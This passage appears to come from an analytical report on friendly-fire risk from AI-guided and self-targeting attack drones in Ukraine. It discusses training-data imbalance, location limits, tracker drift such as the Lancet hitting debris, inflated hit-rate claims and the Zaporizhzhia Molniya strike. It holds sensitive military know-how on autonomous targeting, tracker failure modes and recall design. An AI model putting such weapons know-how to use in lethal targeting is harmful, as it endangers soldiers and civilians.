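Some evidence supports this. OCHI, a Ukrainian non-profit, has collected 2 million hours of video from more than 15,000 front-line drone crews, according to Kirichenko (2025) in War Room, the US Army War College's online journal. The Ukrainian officer who complained to Euromaidan Press that AI overlooked tanks said developers had trained it on footage of Russian tanks. Merlin Hipp said his company's model had learned from "millions" of videos and from captured Russian data. CSIS inferred that Russia has a large collection of images of Ukrainian and Western equipment because the Lancet can reportedly hit weak points on many types of vehicle.

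The shortage matters only for a model that learns to tell the sides apart, using labels such as "Russian tank". Training compares the model's answers with the correct labels and adjusts the model to reduce its errors. If the training pictures include no Ukrainian tanks, training never corrects the model for calling one Russian.

A model trained on only a few friendly examples may still fail to recognize friendly vehicles. Suppose a training set has 10,000 pictures of enemy vehicles and 100 of friendly ones. A model that calls everything "enemy" is right 99% of the time, and a test with the same mix of pictures would also score it at 99%. Over a village with equal numbers of friendly and enemy vehicles, it would mislabel every friendly vehicle, so half of its labels would be wrong. Developers can avoid this by giving the friendly pictures more weight in training and reporting the error rate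 on friendly vehicles separately.

The shortage may not be severe, because an army can photograph its own vehicles whenever it likes, and ZIR's developers used open-source data, which could easily include both armies. But CSIS also found that Ukrainian companies prefer small models trained on small datasets, because these run on cheap chips and are quick to update. Developers would still have to choose to include pictures of Ukrainian trucks in a small dataset.

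Humphreys says in the Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) that a model without striped trucks in its training data may not recognise them. A Ukrainian model might fail to target a friendly Western vehicle for the same reason. A Ukrainian T-72 wouldn't have this protection, because it closely resembles the Russian T-72s on which the model trained. The developers haven't said publicly how many friendly vehicles their training data contain, so it is plausible but not established that there are few.

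### Searching only where no friends should be

Armies can avoid much of this by relying on location. People mark out an area that should contain no friendly troops, and the weapon attacks only inside it. If that assumption holds, the base rate of friendly troops is zero, so even software that can't tell the sides apart won't strike any.

This is already a common way to set limits. ZIR can accept a mission to find and destroy targets within a specified zone. Salon's *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026) notes that people have generally selected either the target or the target area, including when a Russian drone chose its own aim point at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. A test near Bakhmut was an extreme case of relying on location. Small Wars Journal, citing New Scientist, reports that ten quadcopters flew towards the front line under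 instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and that two Russian soldiers died. Such an instruction is safe for Ukrainians only if none are on the route or in the search area.

Location is an unreliable way to tell the two forces apart because the front isn't a line. *How drones and ground robots are reshaping war in Ukraine* (Zander, 2026) describes "gray zones" and kill zones. A Ukrainian officer told RBC-Ukraine that his side lacks the men to hold every metre, and that five to seven Russian assault groups a day attacked his unit in winter. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian partial battlefield air interdiction enabled recent Russian advances in Pokrovsk* describes a months-long infiltration campaign around Pokrovsk.

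Russian infiltration makes it harder for both armies to use self-targeting drones safely. Ukrainian drones have to look for Russian groups among Ukrainian positions, where an area restriction would bar a self-targeting drone from searching. A Russian self-targeting drone sent to the same area could mistake Russian infiltrators for Ukrainians, and the further the infiltrators advance, the more of them are at risk. Russian commanders may still consider the area safe for such drones because it lies behind the Ukrainian front.

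A drone can also search the wrong place. Jamming often blocks satellite navigation, so the drone has to estimate its position from what its camera sees. The Kyiv Independent watched a test in western Ukraine in which light rain blurred an attack drone's camera and sent it off course for some 20 minutes. The operators did not intervene, and the drone eventually corrected itself and reached its practice target, a car. Over a real front, a self-targeting drone with the same fault could spend those 20 minutes looking for targets above its own side's troops. Even a heading error of only three degrees puts a drone about one kilometre off course after 20 kilometres.

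A boundary on a map also requires software that keeps the drone within it. According to CSIS, seven V2U drones left their planned mission in May 2025 after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians, circled and then attacked. If that account is right, choosing the area in advance did not control where those drones struck.

Finally, friendly troops move, so drones need current information about their positions. Ukraine's military wants every autonomous system to have access to a shared, real-time picture of friendly and enemy movements, which CSIS describes as a long-term aim. Many units still exchange information in group chats, some of which receive thousands of unstructured messages a day. Jamming can also stop updates from reaching a drone in flight. V2Us that Ukrainians recovered in October and November 2025 had no modem, so nobody could have sent them an update that a Russian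 unit had moved.

The distance a commander needs to leave between friendly troops and the search area can be estimated roughly:

safety distance = uncertainty about the front + navigation error + speed of friendly troops × (age of the last report + flight time)

Suppose the position of the front and the drone's navigation are each uncertain by one kilometre. The last report of friendly positions is 30 minutes old at launch, and the drone flies for 15 minutes. Infantry walking at 4 km/h could have covered 3 kilometres in that time, so the search area must be 5 kilometres from the reported friendly positions. For a truck driving at 30 km/h, the distance is 24.5 kilometres. These figures assume the worst case, in which friendly troops head straight for the search area, but a shorter distance would leave their safety to chance. Janes suggests that discipline in following established procedures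 may do a lot to limit fratricide, in this case by keeping troops where the last report placed them.

Location therefore works best far behind the enemy's front. Ukraine's drone campaign against Russian supply vehicles reaches up to 200 kilometres back, where Ukrainian trucks are very unlikely to be. But Radio Tavisupleba points out that civilians use the same roads. De Cubber warns that a model trained on military buses must not mistake school buses for them, and moving the search area away from friendly troops does not prevent that error.

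### Who is worried, and about what

OSINTukraine's *Ukrainian one-way attack drones adopt AI-assisted targeting while keeping humans in control* summarises an article in the German newspaper BILD about strike videos from near Pokrovsk. In the videos, software draws green boxes around possible targets, and a box turns red after the operator approves an attack. BILD also quoted Sergey Sumlenny, who heads the Berlin-based European Resilience Initiative Center. He said that drones did not yet strike fully automatically because the front was too chaotic and they might hit their own side's equipment. This is an outside analyst's explanation of the practice, not a commander's order.

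Drone pilots also want a person to identify the target, though not necessarily for that reason. Danylo ("Kasper"), a pilot in Ukraine's 108th Territorial Defence Brigade, told Kirichenko that AI can help with targeting only after a human has identified the threat. Vasyl ("Whiskas"), of the 128th Mountain Assault Brigade, objected to trusting algorithms with human lives. Neither man's reported comments mention friendly fire, but Kasper's rule would still reduce it if the pilot can tell the sides apart better than the software can. Ihor Raikov, a platoon commander in Ukraine's National Guard, was worried about missing enemies. He told Kazantsev and Miroshnychenko that only a person can find the Russians because they hide so well.

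Ukrainian officials and developers acknowledge the problem in more general terms. A spokesperson for Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence-technology organisation, told RFE/RL that correctly identifying enemy targets was still an issue. "Jack", a National Guard drone programmer, told Euromaidan Press that nobody, including the Russians, had cleanly solved reliability and identification. Hipp is more optimistic and expects his company's next model to match the best drone pilots. But his examples concern finding targets in smoke or bad weather, which is a different skill from recognising a Ukrainian crew in a Russian tank.

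The evidence of Russian concern is much weaker. Euromaidan Press attributes its account of Russian worries to unnamed sources and quotes no Russian who holds that view. Russian bloggers have written about AI targeting, but mainly about Ukrainian drones finding Russian troops. Military Informant discussed whether stripes would fool those drones, and another blogger, whom Kirichenko cites, warned that AI would make camouflage and deception nearly impossible. Neither comment deals with Russian drones attacking Russians. Russia has said less and less about its military AI since 2022, so the lack of public complaints may reflect secrecy as much as confidence.

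## Drones that follow a target chosen by a pilot

In pilot-selected lock-on, the most common form of AI guidance on both sides, the pilot judges which side a target is on. Friendly fire can still happen if the pilot chooses the wrong target, if the lock moves to another object, or if something changes after the pilot loses contact with the drone.

### From lock-on to impact

Drone manufacturers told CSIS that VGI-9 is one of the most widely used targeting systems for Ukrainian FPV drones. The pilot flies the drone to the target area and searches the video for a target, with an enlarged view in one corner of the screen. After the pilot confirms the target by eye and activates the lock, the drone makes its final approach without further input. If the radio link still works, the pilot can make small corrections, for example to hit a tank where its armour is thinnest.

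A module from another Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, costs about $50 to $100. When the pilot flips a switch, a red square appears around the target. One algorithm then follows the target while another flies the drone.

The main purpose of target-following software is to get past jammers. According to CSIS, Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach roughly 200 to 300 metres, so a pilot who locks on from farther away doesn't need the radio link for the last stretch. Without such software, a drone that loses contact either falls or flies straight on, as Reuters' *Ukraine rushes to create AI-enabled war drones* (2024) explains.

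Early footage of these systems was hard to interpret. Militarnyi's *FPV drones with autonomous guidance system emerge in Ukraine* describes a video in which a drone locks on, jamming cuts the link and the drone still hits its target. The War Zone thought the claims about such videos were a bit overblown, because an autopilot that merely holds the drone's course could produce similar footage. The difference matters for friendly fire because a drone that only holds its course hits whatever is in its path, even if a friendly vehicle has replaced the enemy one.

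Russia has similar weapons. The Institute for the Study of War reports that Russian developers announced serial production of the Tyuvik, a light attack drone, in May 2025. They say it can strike on its own after an operator chooses the target. CSIS's *Russia Probably Has Not Used AI-Enabled Weapons in Ukraine* concludes that operators also choose targets for an older Russian drone, the KUB-BLA, partly because operators of a nearly identical-looking Israeli drone select targets from the video feed.

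### How software keeps hold of an object

In the simplest version, the software saves the patch of the image that the pilot marked. In each new frame, it compares this template with nearby patches, scores each for similarity and moves the box to the best match. The drone then steers towards the box. At 30 frames a second, a truck driving at 60 km/h moves only about 56 centimetres between frames, so the software can search close to the last position.

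The template, the software's stored image of the target, can't stay fixed, because the target looks ten times as wide from 50 metres as from 500 metres and the viewing angle changes as the drone dives. The software therefore blends a little of each new image patch into the template. Suppose the video runs at 30 frames per second and each frame replaces 10% of the template. If smoke hides the vehicle for one second, only about 4% of the template still comes from the earlier picture (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04). When the smoke clears from in front of the vehicle, the template may match a drifting cloud of it better than the vehicle.

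When the similarity score drops, a developer can have the tracker stop updating its stored appearance of the target, predict the target's position from its earlier movement, and search a wider area once the view clears. This works better around smoke and trees, but the wider search may include other vehicles. A truck at 60 km/h travels about 17 metres in one second, and by then the truck behind it may be near the place where the first one disappeared.

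Distance makes all of this harder. From 500 metres, a vehicle six metres long is less than four pixels wide through the 120-degree camera from the armband example, even side-on, which leaves very little to distinguish it from another vehicle or a bush. A lens with a 30-degree view would make the vehicle about 15 pixels wide but show much less of the surroundings.

Newer software tries to recognise the object as well as match its pixels. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, the founder of The Fourth Law, told the Kyiv Independent that his company's software can recognise a target as it passes through shadows or treelines. This should make the tracker less likely to jump to bushes or rubble. It helps less when two tanks of the same model drive close together, because both are the same kind of object.

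Ukrainian users have reported mixed results. "Michael", commander of the Typhoon drone unit of Ukraine's National Guard, called his unit's tests "quite inconclusive". He said the software could lock on only if the target stood out clearly from its background, which was especially difficult in summer. He thought the feature could be useful against cars, motorcycles and small groups of infantry on roads. His comments appear in *Forbes: Ukrainian AI drones claim 80% hit rate*, Euromaidan Press' summary of a March 2025 article by the journalist David Hambling. Two months later, a Ukrainian manufacturer cited by the Institute for the Study of War still described the technology as "raw" and reported trouble following moving targets.

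When nothing in view closely matches the pilot's target, the software can either drop the lock or follow the best match it has. Dropping the lock may waste the drone, while following a weak match may send it into something else. A manufacturer that wants a high hit rate has some reason to accept weaker matches, but dropping the lock is safer when friendly troops are nearby.

### The Lancet's errors

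The clearest public example of a lock moving in combat comes from the Lancet, a Russian attack drone made by Zala. Russia introduced machine vision on the Lancet-3 in the second half of 2023. The Institute for the Study of War describes footage from January 2024 in which a Lancet-3 locked onto an armoured vehicle, then turned away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. The debris may have matched the template better than the vehicle did, but nobody outside the manufacturer can check that without the software.

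A few weeks later, Hambling noticed that new Lancet videos no longer showed the box around the target or the words "target locked". He concluded that Russia had released the feature too early and withdrawn it. Three specialists consulted for Breaking Defense's *The revolution that wasn't* all thought this probable. One of them, Alexander Kott, a former chief scientist at the US Army Research Laboratory, said he had seen no independent confirmation and doubted there could be any.

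By March 2025, Hambling thought that the developers seemed to have solved the problem, and that about a third of Lancet attacks used the lock. SOFX, a military news site, reports that a refined version can distinguish vehicle types such as the Gvozdika self-propelled gun and the Leopard 2 tank. That might prevent the drone from locking onto debris, but it would not protect a Russian Gvozdika next to a Ukrainian one, since both armies use the Soviet design. There is no published error rate for either version.

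Accounts also conflict on how much the Lancet's operator does. After Lancet debris fell in central Kyiv in March 2026, Ukrainian military intelligence said that an operator guides the drone in real time and that Russia is trying to add elements of autonomous guidance, according to UNN's *The GUR confirmed "Lancet" debris during a Russian attack*. In TSN's *How AI-guided Lancet drone reached central Kyiv*, retired major Oleksii Hetman said instead that drones of this kind carry a stored picture of an object and search for it. Military intelligence's account is better supported, because the agency had catalogued the drone's components. But if Russia is testing autonomous guidance, Hetman could still be right about some Lancets, which would then no longer depend on a pilot to choose the target.

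### Where friendly fire can still enter

When a pilot chooses the target, software can't label a friendly truck as a target and attack it without human approval, but the pilot can still make the same mistake. *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a Reuters article, describes a strike 20 kilometres away on "what appeared to be a Russian tank". The Ukrainian pilot, called Mex, told Reuters he couldn't have hit it without the guidance system. The system's lock helped him hit the tank but did not confirm that it was Russian.

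Jamming can make the pilot's identification worse, because it gives the pilot a reason to lock on early, while the target is still very small on the screen. Enlarging the image doesn't help much if it only makes the same pixels bigger. A marking that identifies a vehicle as friendly may become readable only in the final second, when the link may already have failed.

Units can reduce this risk by having someone other than the FPV pilot identify the target. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, describes Ukrainian units in which a reconnaissance drone operator identifies the target, an officer on duty authorises the attack and a separate FPV pilot carries it out. The reconnaissance operator often has a better view than the pilot. However, the pilot still has to find the same vehicle, which could be difficult if several similar ones are nearby. Ukrainian operators also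 plan flights in an application called Mission Control, which the Institute for the Study of War says they use to avoid friendly fire.

Even if the pilot chooses the right target, the drone's lock can later jump to something else. The pilot may notice and correct this, but only while the link to the drone works. The Lancet footage shows a lock jumping onto debris, but the idea that one could jump onto a friendly vehicle is an inference.

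The situation can also change during the approach. At 100 km/h, a drone needs 18 seconds to cover 500 metres. In that time a soldier running at 10 km/h covers 50 metres, enough to reach the target vehicle from the next building. The pilot may also hear over the radio that the vehicle is friendly. If a jammer cuts the pilot's link to the drone 200 to 300 metres from the target, the pilot can't act on such a warning during the last 7 to 11 seconds. Longer-range jammers can cut the link much earlier.

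Friendly jammers can also cause this problem. Vadym Sukharevskyi, the commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, said that Ukrainian jamming frequently interferes with Ukrainian drones, according to CSIS. If a pilot mistakenly locked a drone onto a Ukrainian vehicle carrying a jammer, the jammer would mainly take away the pilot's last chance to turn the drone away, whereas it might save the crew from a manually flown drone. This is an inference from how the systems work, not a reported incident.

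*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes autonomy that takes over after a lost connection as a fail-safe for completing the mission. Scharre used "fail-safe" for a person who can stop a faulty weapon. With pilot-selected lock-on, the two fail-safes conflict, because the software completes the strike just when the person can no longer stop it. A designer could make the drone abort whenever it loses the link, but then jamming would again protect the target.

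Fibre-optic drones largely avoid that choice. The pilot controls them through a thin cable that jammers can't disrupt. The pilot can still misidentify a vehicle, but can watch the approach and turn the drone away if they notice the mistake before impact. According to the Institute for the Study of War, both armies shifted towards these drones in 2024 and early 2025, while machine vision was performing poorly.

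### Where the 80% hit rate comes from

Many accounts of AI-guided drones use hit rates as evidence that the technology works. A hit rate is the share of drones that reach the object their pilots chose. If a pilot chooses a friendly vehicle and the drone hits it, that strike counts as a success.

The popular claim that AI raised FPV hit rates from 30–50% to about 80% combines an estimate with a forecast. Max Makarchuk, who leads work on AI at Brave1, told Reuters in July 2024 that most FPV units hit their targets 30–50% of the time, and new pilots as little as 10%. He predicted that AI-operated drones could reach around 80%. The Christian Science Monitor still reported the 80% figure as a prediction that November. By October 2025, Kirichenko was presenting the same numbers as a result Ukraine had already achieved, without describing any new measurement. None of these accounts included an independent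 check of the estimate or the forecast.

Other figures also suggest that autonomy raises success rates, but they have similar weaknesses. Front-line operators told CSIS that most cheap FPV missions succeed only 10–15% of the time, and that highly skilled operators reach 30–50%. CSIS puts the rate with autonomous navigation at around 70–80%, based on interviews rather than a controlled trial. Azhnyuk claimed a rise from 20% to 80% in one brigade that uses his products, but he called the results preliminary and has a commercial interest in them.

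Michael disputed that 80% was beyond human pilots, arguing that a skilled pilot with good, properly configured equipment could match it. But operators gave CSIS a figure of 30–50%, so the baseline is uncertain too. A fair comparison would need similar pilots, targets and jamming, with the lock on for some flights and off for others.

A unit's hit rate also depends on which flights it counts. Hambling reported that jamming brings down at least half of FPVs before they reach their targets. If half the drones get close enough to lock on and 80% of those hit, only 40% of all the drones launched hit. That is within the range Makarchuk gave for drones without AI, so a figure of 80% means little unless the source says which flights it covers.

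Even an accurate hit rate wouldn't show how often pilots choose a friendly target by mistake. Suppose pilots launch 100 drones and unknowingly choose a friendly vehicle twice. At a hit rate of 40%, the drones hit an average of 39.2 enemy vehicles and 0.8 friendly ones. At 80%, they hit 78.4 enemy vehicles and 1.6 friendly ones. Friendly vehicles take 2% of the hits in both cases, but friendly-fire hits per 100 launches double. An army that used the better guidance to launch half as many drones would hit as many friendly vehicles as before.

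### The ministry's claims of September 2026

In September 2026, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence announced in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* that successful strikes using AI guidance had increased tenfold since the beginning of the year. The ministry did not say how many strikes there were at either date or how many failed, and it cited no outside check. Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says* repeats the figure and attributes it to the ministry and Brave1, so it is not independent confirmation.

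The ministry's tenfold increase in successful strikes could also have come from units launching ten times as many AI-guided drones with the same hit rate, rather than from the drones becoming more reliable. In that case, if pilots misidentified targets as often as before, friendly-fire hits with these drones would also have risen tenfold.

The same announcement described a test of seven companies' guidance systems. The drones were multirotors larger than 10 inches that could carry at least 2 kilograms. Each had to fly 2 kilometres, detect and acquire a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Teams had up to three attempts and needed two hits to pass. Six of the seven passed, and the ministry recommended their systems for procurement.

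The test is better evidence than a manufacturer's own hit rate because every company faced the same task. It also suggests progress since May 2025, when the manufacturer cited above said FPV cameras could not recognise targets from 500 metres, although the newer drones may have carried better cameras. However, the organisations that ran the test also promote the technology, and no outside body has published a check of the results.

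Two hits in three attempts is a fairly low bar. If every attempt has the same chance p of a hit, a team passes with probability 3p² − 2p³. A system with a 50% hit rate would pass half the time, and one with an 80% hit rate about 90% of the time. If all seven systems hit only half the time, the chance of six or more passing would be 6%, so they probably did better than that on average. The result can't show whether their true hit rate is closer to 70% or 90%.

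The ministry says that a human still makes the decision to strike. Its published scenario had one designated target and no friendly vehicle that a pilot might mistake for it, so it did not test that decision. It also had no similar vehicle to which the lock could jump. A test of friendly-fire risk could put two vehicles of the same model on one road, mark one as friendly and let them pass each other behind trees. Evaluators could then count how often pilots chose the friendly vehicle and how often the drone switched to it after a pilot had chosen correctly.

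## Drones that choose their own target

When a self-targeting drone attacks, nobody has checked the particular object it is aiming for. The best-documented example is a Russian strike on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed three civilians. The strike is relevant to friendly fire because the same drone could attack Russian troops if its operators sent it somewhere else with different target categories.

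### The strike on Zaporizhzhia

The New York Times published the main investigation, Kramer's *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (2026), on 24 August. It relies on drone experts, Ukrainian commanders and the forensic team that examined the wreckage. They said operators programmed a small fixed-wing Molniya drone to fly to a particular petrol station. Near the station, the drone's software chose its exact target, most likely propane tanks. The drone hit a wall before reaching the target and exploded.

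A later account, Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, puts the station 14 kilometres from the front line and says the wall belonged to an apartment building, with people sheltering nearby. Another, in The Insider, reports that the drone failed to get around a building close to the station. The explosion killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksiy Svirin (41) and Roman Karpiy (48).

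According to these accounts, the drone failed at flying, and nobody has reported that it mistook something else for a propane tank, so the strike is not a documented false positive either. A person who only approved the target might not have prevented the crash, but a pilot watching live video might have steered around the building, or seen the people and turned away.

### What the wreckage shows

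Some of the drones that Russia tested in Zaporizhzhia failed to explode and stayed largely intact. Ukrainian officials showed Times reporters the remains of two. Each contained a Jetson Orin, a minicomputer made by the American company Nvidia, with prices starting at $249. Nvidia confirmed the identification from photographs. The drones had video cameras but no antennas. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), the fatal drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals.

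Russia had not encrypted the module, so Ukrainian officials could read its contents. They said they found terrain images for navigation and code that showed what the drone had learned to recognise and attack. Kramer gives propane tanks as an example, and the Czech public broadcaster's news channel ČT24 adds petrol pumps. Kramer also mentions "military truck" and "person", but as general examples of what such software can learn. Nobody has reported finding those two categories in the wreckage.

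The rest is inference, and some of it is stronger than the rest.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No antennas and no radio signals | Nobody steered the drones during the attack | Whether they picked objects or flew to fixed coordinates |
| A camera and a Jetson Orin module | The drones could run recognition software on board | Which software they ran |
| Stored images of terrain | The drones could find their way by landmarks | What they did on arrival |
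| Code that revealed types of target | The software could look for propane tanks | Which object the fatal drone was heading for |

The Nvidia module alone is weak evidence of self-targeting. *Ukraine Reportedly Shoots Down Russia's New AI‑Powered Shahed‑136 Drone* (Litnarovych, 2025) describes a long-range attack drone with the same module and a radio modem that let operators fly it by hand from up to 150 kilometres away. The code is the best evidence, but the public has only the Ukrainian officials' description of it. Reporters photographed the hardware, but no outside laboratory has published an analysis of the software.

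It is also unclear how much of this evidence comes from the drone that killed people. Meduza points out that the Times article doesn't show that drone's wreckage. ČT24 says the drone survived in unexpectedly good condition, but that is hard to reconcile with an explosion that killed three people, so the description may refer to one of the duds. The forensic team did examine debris from the fatal strike. It is reasonable to assume, though not established, that drones of the same type, flying together without radio signals, carried the same software.

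Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, described the weapon to Kramer as "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". If he is right about the training, a shortage of footage of friendly vehicles is a less convincing explanation for friendly fire, because developers who build training scenes on a computer can add their own army's trucks as easily as the enemy's. But a computer model of a clean truck may not look much like a muddy truck under a net.

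Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told the Times that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system causing civilian deaths. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) restated this more broadly, as the first deaths inflicted by Russia without a human in the loop. Repetition by other outlets would not make the story better supported, since they would all be relying on the same investigation.

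### The V2U

The V2U is a Russian attack drone that reportedly chooses its own targets too. Ukraine's military intelligence agency took apart recovered V2Us and found a Jetson Orin module, a Sony light sensor, an Intel wireless adapter and many Chinese parts, according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*. The drone works out where it is by comparing its camera picture with stored photographs of the ground, so it depends less on satellite navigation. The agency says the Jetson module also lets the drone select targets.

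Reports in 2025 disagreed about whether drones could choose their own targets. The Institute for the Study of War wrote in June that drones with machine vision couldn't yet distinguish targets independently and still relied on human intelligence. OECD's *Russian V2U AI-Powered Strike Drone Deployed in Ukraine* (2025), an entry in an AI incident database, collects conflicting press reports from the same month. Euromaidan Press reported autonomous strikes by the V2U in Ukraine's Sumy region, while a Kyiv Post article said that current drones did not use AI for control. By August 2026, dev.ua's *Autonomous Russian AI drone with NVIDIA chip killed three civilians in Zaporizhia* listed the V2U and the Molniya as drones that operate with no person involved in the decision.

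The recovered parts show that the V2U can see, navigate and run a recognition model, but not which categories the model looks for, so they can't establish whether the drone chooses its own targets. The examples from late 2025 that had no modem are more informative, because nobody could have picked a target for them in flight. They must either attack a target that people chose before launch or choose one themselves.

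The drones' behaviour is better evidence of target selection. If CSIS is right that seven V2Us left their planned mission in May 2025 after detecting vehicles and civilians, their software was responding to camera images and looking for something much more common near the front than propane tanks. Newsbeast's *«Terminator» στο μέτωπο της Ουκρανίας*, a Greek report, cites Bondar's analysis that Russian systems recognise vehicles, infrastructure and human activity, though without full autonomy at every stage of a mission. Those categories would also cover Russian troops.

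### Ukraine's tests in Crimea

Ukraine has also tested self-targeting drones on real targets. Mykhailo Fedorov, who had just lost his job as defence minister, said in an interview for Kramer's *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says* (2026) that Ukraine had struck Russian-occupied Crimea with a drone that had no radio connection to a pilot and chose its own targets. Ukraine had not mass-produced the drone. Digital Trends reports that the targets were fuel storage sites and military equipment, and that Fedorov said the tests killed no civilians.

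All of this depends on Fedorov's account. He was in a position to know, but he also campaigned for robotic warfare as minister and named this weapon among the technologies he would like to work on in the private sector. He gave no number of flights, hits or misses in the published interview. In his statement about civilians, he didn't say whether the drones hit the right objects.

Ukraine officially doesn't field weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). Testing such a weapon differs from fielding it, but the difference is small when the test is a strike on an enemy fuel depot.

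According to the same article, the ten quadcopters that reportedly flew towards the front near Bakhmut were tested around mid-2024 near Chasiv Yar, a contested town west of the city. The drones cut their communications link and then searched for targets. The test became public only in June 2026. The claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, and Kyiv has not confirmed it.

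### Why these drones did not need to recognise a side

In Zaporizhzhia and Crimea, people had removed most of the friendly-fire risk before launch by choosing the location. The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia was 14 kilometres from the front, in a city that Ukraine held. If the positions of the front and the drone were each off by one kilometre, and the last report of Russian positions was 45 minutes old when the drone arrived, a Russian soldier would have had to travel 12 kilometres straight to the station at 16 km/h, through the Ukrainian defences. Crimea lies far behind the Russian front, so Ukrainian vehicles were very unlikely to be near the military equipment there.

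Choosing a propane tank at a petrol station as the target also reduced the risk. The tank doesn't move, so a planner can find it on a satellite image and be fairly sure it will still be there, on the same side of the front. Even if a navigation error had taken the drone back over Russian positions, it would have been searching for something that Russian infantry don't usually have with them. It could still have mistaken a barrel or a fuel truck for a propane tank, but propane tanks are much rarer than people, so the risk was lower than for a drone searching for people.

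These two protections can work separately. Military equipment in Crimea can move, so a Ukrainian drone looking for it depends more on location. A drone sent to destroy a particular bridge close to the front could rely more on the object, provided no friendly troops were crossing.

According to Kramer, some experts argue that armies should be required to put AI in their weapons because an ordinary bomb or shell cannot detect what it will hit. This argument is good for fixed targets far from friendly troops. A drone that corrects its aim by camera can be more accurate than a munition programmed with coordinates. Even here, the technology has limits. In the Zaporizhzhia strike, the drone recognised a tank but failed to get around a building.

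The argument is weaker near friendly forces. A shell that lands within 100 metres of its aim point threatens an area of about 0.03 square kilometres. A drone searching a square two kilometres wide covers 4 square kilometres, around 130 times as much. The shell is unlikely to hit a friendly truck at the far edge of that square, but the drone may fly over and attack it. The drone carries only one warhead, so it won't cause 130 times as many friendly-fire hits, but it puts many more friendly forces at risk of being its target.

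### The same drone near the front

Suppose an army gives the Zaporizhzhia drone a new target category, "military truck", and sends it to search a road a few kilometres from the front. The hardware stays the same, and the software may recognise trucks as well as it recognised propane tanks, but three things get worse.

The label no longer excludes the army's own property, so even a correct recognition can send the drone into a friendly truck.

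The planner's information also starts to go out of date at launch. Hindustan Times summarises the International Committee of the Red Cross's definition of an autonomous weapon as one whose user doesn't choose, or even know, the specific target or the precise time and place of the strike. This uncertainty is small if the intended target is a propane tank, but if it is a truck, the uncertainty may extend to every vehicle that enters the area after launch.

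Finally, nobody can call the drone back, because it has no antennas to receive a signal from the launching unit. dev.ua notes that a drone without antennas has no control signal for the enemy to intercept or jam. The lack of a signal also hides the operator.

The value of recall depends on how quickly things change. Suppose that a planner has confirmed there are no friendly trucks in the area at launch, and that in each minute there is a 1% chance that one drives in and stays. After t minutes:

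chance that a friendly truck is in the area = 1 − 0.99ᵗ

If the drone attacks 20 minutes after launch, the chance that a friendly truck has arrived by then is 18%. Now suppose the drone has a working radio link, and the operator learns of every friendly truck's arrival within three minutes and calls off the attack if there has been one. Only a truck that arrived in the last three minutes can be there without the operator knowing, and the chance of that is 3%. If there is also one enemy truck and the drone is equally likely to see either first, the risk of hitting the friendly one is about 9% without recall and 1.5% with it.

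Those numbers overstate the benefit of being able to recall a drone, because real units report late or not at all, and jamming may break the link when the operator needs it. An army can get some of the benefit without a radio by making the drone destroy itself if it has not attacked within five minutes of launch. This limit reduces the chance that a friendly truck has entered the area from 18% to 5%, but it also shortens the drone's range and wastes more drones.

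A drone could also carry a receiver for a coded abort signal. The receiver wouldn't give away the drone's position, because it doesn't transmit. Jamming could block the signal, which would leave the drone about as dangerous as one with no receiver. The enemy might also learn to copy the code and send attacking drones away. None of the accounts of the Molniya or the V2U describes such a receiver.

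The ability to recall drones matters more when an army launches several at once, as Russia did in Zaporizhzhia. Suppose six drones reach an area one minute apart and the first hits a friendly truck. The crew of the next truck gets a warning to the drone unit three and a half minutes later. The unit can still stop the fifth and sixth drones, but only if it has a radio link to them. All six run the same software, so if a fault in it caused the first mistake, the others may well repeat it.

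### Searching for people

The category "person" is worse still, because it covers soldiers of both armies, medics, civilians, and people who are wounded or trying to surrender. The drone also has no pilot who might recall that a friendly squad is walking back along that track.

The share of friendly soldiers in the area also understates the risk, because the drone attacks people it can see. Suppose ten Russian infiltrators and ten Ukrainian soldiers are in a village behind the Ukrainian front, and a Ukrainian self-targeting drone searches for the Russians. The Russians stay under cover 90% of the time. The Ukrainians hold the village and are in the open half of the time, bringing up supplies and carrying out the wounded. On average, the drone can see five Ukrainians for every Russian. If it attacks a visible person at random, it has an 83% chance of hitting a Ukrainian, although only half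 of the soldiers in the village are Ukrainian.

The Ukrainians could hide whenever one of their own drones is on its way. Somebody would have to warn every squad, including the ones that have lost radio contact, and the soldiers couldn't do anything else while they hid. They would also have to stay hidden until they knew the drone had crashed or attacked, and a drone without a transmitter can't send them that information.

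The reported test near Chasiv Yar came closer to this situation than the strikes on Zaporizhzhia and Crimea did. In the reported account, Kokhanovskyy doesn't explain how Ukrainian commanders made sure that nobody from their own side was ahead of the drones.

### The public record

None of the accounts of the Zaporizhzhia strike, the V2U or the Ukrainian tests includes a confirmed case of a self-targeting drone hitting its own side. This is weak evidence that it has never happened, because the reporters and investigators were looking into other questions. The closest documented error by a drone with machine vision is the Lancet that turned away from an armoured vehicle and hit debris, but an operator had chosen its target.

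Most of the known uses took place far from the launching side's troops, so they could hardly have caused friendly fire. The Chasiv Yar test involved only ten drones. Even if none of them hit a Ukrainian, that result would be consistent with a friendly-fire rate of up to 26% per drone, at 95% confidence. This calculation treats the ten flights as independent trials, but the drones used the same software on the same day, so they provide less information than ten independent trials would.

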